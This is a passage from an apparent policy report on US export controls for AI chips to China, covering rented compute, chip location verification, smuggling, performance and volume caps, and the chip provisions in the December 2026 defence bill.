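- BIS can approve licences, and it hasn't published how strict it will be.
- Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, are exempt. The same chips can train language models, so officials will need some way to check what customers run.
- Data centres in the United States aren't covered, because no chip leaves the country.

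So far, only about 13 percent of China's remote access comes from data centres in the United States, and ByteDance accounts for most of that, according to a Center for Technology and Statecraft report described in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). The center expected ByteDance to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026, with a possible range of 10,000 to 200,000. Some of those chips may serve TikTok's American business, of which ByteDance still owns a fifth. Chinese companies may avoid American sites because the American government can spy on them more easily there.

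Jensen Huang told senators in December that there was "largely no difference" between renting chips and having them. For training a model, he is mostly right. But Washington can order a cloud company to cut off a customer, and it can't take back a chip that is already in China. Someone who wants to keep leverage over China could therefore reasonably prefer rentals to sales.

Rented chips should also be easier to police than smuggled ones. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates monitoring based on these records as possible today, although no provider can see what its customers rent elsewhere. Software can also recognise AI training from power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has shown that it works when customers try to hide what they are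 doing.

It's less clear that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is committed to the rule. The agency said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Even after the rule came out, SemiAnalysis expected the big Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing of foreign data centres between 2026 and 2029.

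### Checking where a chip is

Export controls depend on someone being able to find out where a chip is after the sale, but, as Ansari points out, the controls provide no way to do this. BIS and Nvidia have to rely on paperwork and visits. Location verification would provide some of the evidence from the chip itself.

In the simplest version, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can't be further away than:

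distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to an AI chip and gets a reply in 6 thousandths of a second. Light travels about 1,800 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 900 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't in China.

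A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip might be in China or in Malaysia on a bad connection. If the chip doesn't reply at all, the owner may have smuggled it, unplugged it or put it on a private network. Location verification can therefore clear most chips and give inspectors a short list of the rest. If 50,000 chips stopped responding from one company's data centres, as might have happened in the Megaspeed case, officials could know within days.

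Location verification wouldn't help with renting, because a chip in Malaysia reports the same location whoever is using it. It also wouldn't help with older chips that Nvidia can't update. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software for its customers, starting with Blackwell chips, but had made it optional. Smugglers have no reason to install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make some form of verification compulsory.

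Nvidia has long objected to building controls into its chips. In August 2025 it argued that hidden access or a remote off switch would give hackers a way to attack hospitals, banks and other customers. This is a good argument against an off switch, but a weaker one against a chip that only answers a timing test. Even so, any new function could contain a flaw, and an attacker who stole the secret keys could fake the answers.

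Customer trust may be the bigger problem. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a tracking system or a back door. Buyers in the Gulf or Europe might also dislike telling an American company where their chips are, and a Chinese competitor could advertise chips without location tracking. But Huawei has few chips to sell abroad, so Washington could probably introduce the requirement now at less commercial risk than in 2030.

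The servers and software would cost little compared with the chips. Most of the expense would come from investigating chips that failed the test and from honest customers having to explain network faults. BIS would need more inspectors to keep up with the failed tests.

### What leaky controls still achieve

The table uses the earlier formula for chip sales to show how many months longer the American lead would be if China had never had the smuggled or rented chips. It replaces Zakaria's figure for smuggled chips with Epoch AI's higher one, which brings China's compute to about 3.05 million H100e. In the table, g is the yearly growth of effective compute.

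| Source of compute | H100e | Months at g = 4 | Months at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Rented foreign chips | 1,026,000 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Both | 1,686,000 | 7.0 | 4.2 |

At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggling alone would account for 2.7 to 4.4 months. The figures overstate what better enforcement could gain, because some buyers who lost one source would turn to another. But the middle estimates suggest that Washington could gain more from the remote-access rule, which is also easier to enforce, than from stopping every smuggler.

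Even with heavy smuggling, controls can leave China with much less compute than open sales would, because smuggled chips are expensive and arrive late. Epoch AI reports that they may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, the money spent on 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents would have bought 1 to 1.3 million in a legal market. And because the world's AI compute is growing so fast, a chip that arrives six months late makes up a 45 percent smaller share of the total than it would have on time.

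That is a reason to keep denial despite smuggling, but it doesn't justify every rule meant to enforce denial. The new licence requirement for five countries affects every foreign buyer of advanced chips there, including universities and local cloud firms with no Chinese customers. It also favours their American competitors, which are exempt. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft report, told Rogelberg that smugglers will probably move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

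Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* considers a middle path between bargaining with China and strict enforcement the most likely outcome. Under such a policy, the government could easily keep rules that smugglers evade and only honest companies follow. Trade figures for 2027 could help show whether the five-country licence requirement is such a rule. If the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records closes and no similar gap opens elsewhere, the licences are probably stopping smuggled chips. If a similar gap appears in trade with Japan or Taiwan, the licences have mostly moved the smuggling there, while lawful buyers still have to do the paperwork.

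## Rules between open sale and full denial

Washington has many options between letting China buy every AI chip and letting it buy none. It can limit how fast the exported chips are, how many China gets, which buyers come first or where the chips run. BIS combined several of these limits in its January 2026 rule for the H200. In December Congress came close to passing a stricter combination in the annual defence bill. It would have barred sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but left room for the H200.

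### Where to set a performance ceiling

A fixed ceiling suits people who worry most about China getting the best chips. Officials choose a number, and an exporter can check a chip against it in minutes. BIS chose a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and named the H200 as an example of a chip that qualifies (Federal Register, 2026). A low enough ceiling would have excluded the H200. The table compares four possible ceilings by speed alone, using Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 910C as the best American and Chinese chips in December 2025.

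| Ceiling | TPP limit | H20 (2,368) | H200 (15,832) | B30A (27,000) | B300 (54,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold since 2022 | 4,800 | Below | Above | Above | Above |
| BIS's 2026 rule | 21,000 | Below | Below | Above | Above |
| Half the B300's speed | 27,000 | Below | Below | At the limit | Above |
| 10 percent above the 910C | 13,200 | Below | Above | Above | Above |

Chipmakers can design around a fixed performance limit, as Nvidia did when it gave the H20 a slow processor and fast memory. The limit also falls further behind the best American chips as they improve, so companies press officials to raise it.

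A ceiling that rises with American technology avoids that pressure. It answers the argument that older chips do little harm, so American companies may as well earn money from them. If chip speed doubles every d years and exports stay L years behind, Chinese buyers get this share of the best American chip's speed:

share = 2^(−L / d)

The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, so a lag of 18 months gives China about 48 percent of the best speed. Memory bandwidth has taken more than three years to double, so the same lag gives China over 70 percent of the best bandwidth. Running AI models depends more on memory bandwidth than training them does, so a time lag limits it less. An 18-month lag would have allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025 and, as Chris McGuire pointed out, of Blackwell chips soon afterwards, whether or not China could make anything comparable.

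Paul Triolo's proposal to control only the most advanced chips is a rising ceiling of this kind, and it would have allowed sales of the H200. But the old sliding scale aimed to keep China a couple of generations behind, and the H200 was only one generation behind Blackwell. On a strict reading of the old policy, China would have had to wait for the H200 until Nvidia was selling Rubin.

The main risk in Triolo's plan is that a developer can train a leading model by using more of the older chips. A cluster of H200s costs only about 50 percent more than an equally fast cluster of B300s, so controls on only the newest chips would raise China's costs without capping its computing power. Triolo would also loosen the limits on chipmaking tools, so his plan depends almost entirely on America continuing to improve faster than China.

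John Moolenaar proposes instead tying the ceiling to China's best chip. This would strictly apply Scott Bessent's argument that there is little point in withholding what China can already make. A limit 10 percent above the 910C would have excluded the H200. If it also covered memory bandwidth, it would have excluded even the H20, whose memory is about a quarter faster than the 910C's.

Under an amendment Moolenaar drafted in June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026), officials would also have measured how much of its own demand China could meet and how much AI hardware it held. But they would have to estimate all this from outside, and estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differed by a factor of four. Huawei could also raise the ceiling by exaggerating how good its chips are.

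### Limiting the number of chips

A volume cap answers the argument that the number of chips matters more than the model. Washington could set the cap to protect a chosen lead in computing power. If America has A, China has C and Washington wants to keep at least r times as much as China, it can allow sales of:

A / r − C

On the middle estimates used earlier, America has about 15 million H100 equivalents and China has 2.8 million. Keeping a lead of 5 to 1 would allow about 200,000 H200s, and 4 to 1 would allow about 950,000. BIS's cap works out to just under a million, so it would allow the lead to fall to about 4 to 1.

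The rule's weakness is that nobody knows C very well. With the low estimate for China, a 4-to-1 rule would allow sales of about 2 million H200s. With the high estimate, America's lead is only about 3 to 1, so the rule would allow none.

BIS avoided this problem by tying the cap to American shipments, which Nvidia can count. But a 50 percent limit for each chip is generous in the long run, because if China bought its full allowance of every eligible chip, America would have only twice China's computing power from those chips. The cap is tolerable for an older chip that Americans have mostly stopped buying. It would allow far more sales if BIS applied it to Blackwell, because American companies have bought so many.

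### Giving American buyers first refusal

Under a first-refusal rule, a chipmaker must offer its chips to American companies before it sells them to China. This addresses Elizabeth Warren's complaint that American buyers wait a long time for chips. BIS's January rule has a milder version, in which Nvidia certifies that a sale won't delay an American order.

The effect of a stronger rule on H200 exports would have depended on the price. American companies get better value from Blackwell, so many would probably have turned down H200s at the price Chinese buyers were willing to pay, and Nvidia could then have exported them.

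Congress or BIS would have to define a fair offer, since Nvidia could set a price or delivery date that few American buyers would accept. The shortage may also be in memory or packaging, before there is a finished H200 to offer. In a slump, American buyers would turn down the chips, so the rule would stop limiting exports just when those exports would do the most to narrow the gap.

### Renting the chips or withholding the tools

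Renting out chips lets American companies earn money from Chinese customers while Washington keeps the power to cut off access. Officials could have refused every H200 licence and instead allowed Chinese companies to use the same number of chips in foreign data centres, under a limit on size like the one BIS introduced in November 2026. A Chinese developer could still have trained its models on those chips. Cutting off access later would stop new work, but the developer would keep the weights of any model it had already trained.

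Some members of Congress see renting chips through the cloud as a loophole. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reported that Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026, and that Gottheimer objected to adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy". The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. This check is weak because a company that reports a big customer may lose that customer's business.

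Selling chips while barring chipmaking tools responds to the argument that sales keep China dependent. Washington would allow sales of the H200 and concentrate on restricting the machines and memory that Huawei needs to replace it. This works only if allied countries withhold the machines and China buys the chips, but Beijing mostly prevented those purchases in 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes selling China either powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

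### The GAIN AI Act

Congress first tried to legislate on these choices through a first-refusal requirement. In September 2025 Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed adding one to the defence bill for fiscal 2026, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). The measure, which became known as the GAIN AI Act, covered advanced AI chips bound for China and other "countries of concern".

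The annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), is a good bill to attach this kind of measure to because Congress passes one every year. But a few negotiators settle the final text and can drop a provision without a separate vote. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the GAIN AI Act, with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

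On December 4, 2025, four days before Trump announced the H200 sales, Senator Pete Ricketts introduced the SAFE Chips Act. The bill would have written performance thresholds into law and let the Commerce Department adjust them after a review by officials and Congress, according to Congress.wiki's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025).

### What the House first proposed

The AI Overwatch Act goes further than first refusal. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, drafted a strict version in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) would have required BIS to refuse every licence to sell China a chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more. For chips first sold after January 1, 2026, the ban would have started at the old threshold of 4,800, so Nvidia could not have avoided it by designing a new chip just under 21,000.

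The outright ban in Mast's draft left a familiar gap. The ban depended on a chip's speed and its speed per square millimetre, so a new chip with the H20's processor and faster memory would have escaped it. Such a chip would still have needed a licence, because the draft also required one for any data-centre chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second.

Mast's draft would have begun with a temporary ban that covered the H200. It would have cancelled existing licences, and BIS would have had to refuse new applications within one business day until two weeks after Congress received an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The strategy had to include estimates of China's chip output and a judgement on whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips. The draft set no deadline for the strategy, so the Commerce Department could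 have shortened or prolonged the ban by changing how quickly it wrote the document.

After that, BIS could have approved H200s again, with 30 days' notice to Congress. Officials would have had to certify that each sale wouldn't harm America's lead in total computing power. Together, the chips BIS had approved by May would clearly fail that test, but BYD's 4,000 alone would barely affect the lead. If officials judged each licence separately, they could approve many small sales that add up to a large one.

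The draft also partly served the case for a durable lead, because it would have helped American cloud companies expand abroad without sending chips to China. Trusted American companies could have run advanced chips in most foreign countries without a licence, provided they kept control of the chips and kept at least half of their computing power in the United States.

### What the December bill would do

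The House passed its defence bill on July 22, and the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated between the two chambers on December 8. The negotiated text includes the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. As of December 9, the bill still needed votes in both chambers and Trump's signature, and the House could vote that week, according to *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper 부산일보.

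The final AI Overwatch terms look softer than Mast's draft. BIS must still refuse every licence for chips above a performance line, but it can change the line after 18 months. The June draft made it wait until 24 months after Congress received the strategy. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, the line would stay fixed until June 2028. By then, at the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world would have about six times as much AI computing power, so an exported Blackwell would be a much smaller share of the total.

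Chips below the line, including the H200, remain eligible for licences. The bill caps exports at half the amount of the same chip supplied to American customers, which puts the core of BIS's January rule into law. BIS must send Congress the application and the proposed licence at least 15 days before approving a sale, half the notice in the June draft. Members could use that time to object in public. But blocking a sale would take a new law, which Trump could veto, and 15 days is very little time to pass one.

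The president would therefore keep a good deal of control, because his officials could approve or refuse each H200 sale within the cap and, after 18 months, change which chips are banned. Until then, he couldn't offer China Blackwells in a trade deal. Trump had already said he wouldn't let China have the most advanced chips, so the ban would mostly hold him to his stated policy.

Two other provisions address ways around a sales ban. Chinese companies would need a licence to rent advanced chips abroad above a certain scale. The Chip Security Act would require a security feature on data-centre AI chips exported to any country, so that officials could check for diversion. A June version published by the House Rules Committee (2026) gave the Commerce Department a year to impose this requirement. The requirement would also affect honest customers, and 부산일보 notes that these could include South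 Korean companies buying Nvidia chips.

The bill also addresses distillation. It would give the Commerce Department 210 days to decide whether to blacklist exports to the operators of fake-account networks, which collect answers from American models in bulk.

### The Match Act

The Match Act would restrict sales of two kinds of chipmaking tools to China. The first is the Dutch company ASML's immersion lithography machines, which print fine circuit patterns with deep ultraviolet light. The second is advanced tools for bonding chips together. Current controls on both have gaps that Huawei uses or plans to use.

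Commerce would have 150 days to write the rules. If allied countries hadn't matched them, Washington would extend its own controls to those countries' equipment. This would address American toolmakers' complaint that foreign competitors sell China equipment that they can't, but it would also claim US authority over Dutch and Japanese companies. Stan (2026), in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*, reported that the Dutch government has called this unacceptable and that a Dutch minister went to Washington in December to lobby against it.

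The negotiators exempted factories that foreign companies already own in China, which should protect Samsung's and SK Hynix's. McGuire told Reuters that the tool controls were weaker than in the original bill. The exemption seems a reasonable concession for South Korean cooperation, since the companies are from an allied country. A Dutch refusal to cooperate would be a bigger danger, because ASML's machines need regular servicing and parts, and Washington can't police that work without Dutch help.

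If both acts became law, America would sell China older chips while limiting the tools for making new ones, much as ITIF recommends. Unlike ITIF's proposal, the acts would also firmly ban sales of newer chips, which ITIF's argument about dependence gives less reason to do. Beijing had already denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

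### What the disclosures and the hearing changed

In September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). The same approach had worked against the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, but this time the provisions survived in a weaker form. The lobbying may have helped weaken them, but ordinary bargaining between the two chambers could also explain the change.

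On November 19 Mast used his powers as committee chairman under the export control law to release the records of the H200 licences. He had also written the House's AI Overwatch amendment, so he had a reason to publish them while negotiators were still at work. Nash (2026) reported in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that members of both parties then called for tighter limits.

In the days before he testified, Jensen Huang defended licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence in China and warned that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, EconoTimes reports. The Senate Banking Committee questioned him on December 3 about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said, "We are here today because our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the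 Senate Banking Committee*). Warren, the senior Democrat, wanted to know "why our government let him" put profit ahead of security.

Huang also told the senators that renting chips was almost as good as having them. If so, a ban on Blackwell sales would achieve little while Chinese companies could rent unlimited Blackwells abroad. That supports the bill's licensing of remote access, although Nvidia would presumably want both sales and rentals allowed.

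The Business Times credits the hearing and the criticism of Nvidia with pushing lawmakers to back the package, but the dates suggest a smaller effect. The House had passed its defence bill four months before Mast released the licence records. Scott's approval, which allowed negotiators to include the three measures, came shortly before the hearing began. The records and the coming hearing may have made it harder for him to refuse, and the testimony probably made it harder to remove the measures afterwards. But neither chamber had voted on the final text by December 9, so no vote on it could yet show the hearing's effect.

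### The case against fixing the line in law

A performance limit can become outdated quickly. Nvidia designed chips to get around both the 2022 and the 2023 rules. BIS took about a year to close the first gap, and a limit fixed for 18 months could leave the next gap open longer.

This objection is weaker than it sounds, because BIS can still refuse a licence for any chip below the line. The freeze mainly stops officials from loosening the rules, which they would want to do if Huawei suddenly matched Blackwell, since the ban would then cost Nvidia sales without denying China much. Huawei didn't expect to match even the older H200 until late 2027, so there is only a small risk of that happening before the ban ends in mid-2028.

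Bargaining is a more serious concern. If China cut off rare earths again, Trump couldn't offer Blackwells in return without asking Congress, which might take months while factories ran short of magnets. Supporters of the ban see this as an advantage, because Beijing would have less reason to demand something the president can't give. The truce at Busan in October 2025 gives them some support, since Trump got it without offering Blackwells. He would also still have H200 licences, tariffs and other controls to trade.

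Fixing the line in law could even help Nvidia, which the sudden H20 ban cost billions. If the line couldn't move for 18 months, the company would at least know which chips it could not ship to China in that time, though not whether officials would approve the slower ones or whether Beijing would let them in.

The freeze would also end before Trump leaves office. If he signed the bill in December 2026, his officials could raise the line starting in June 2028, about seven months before his term ends.
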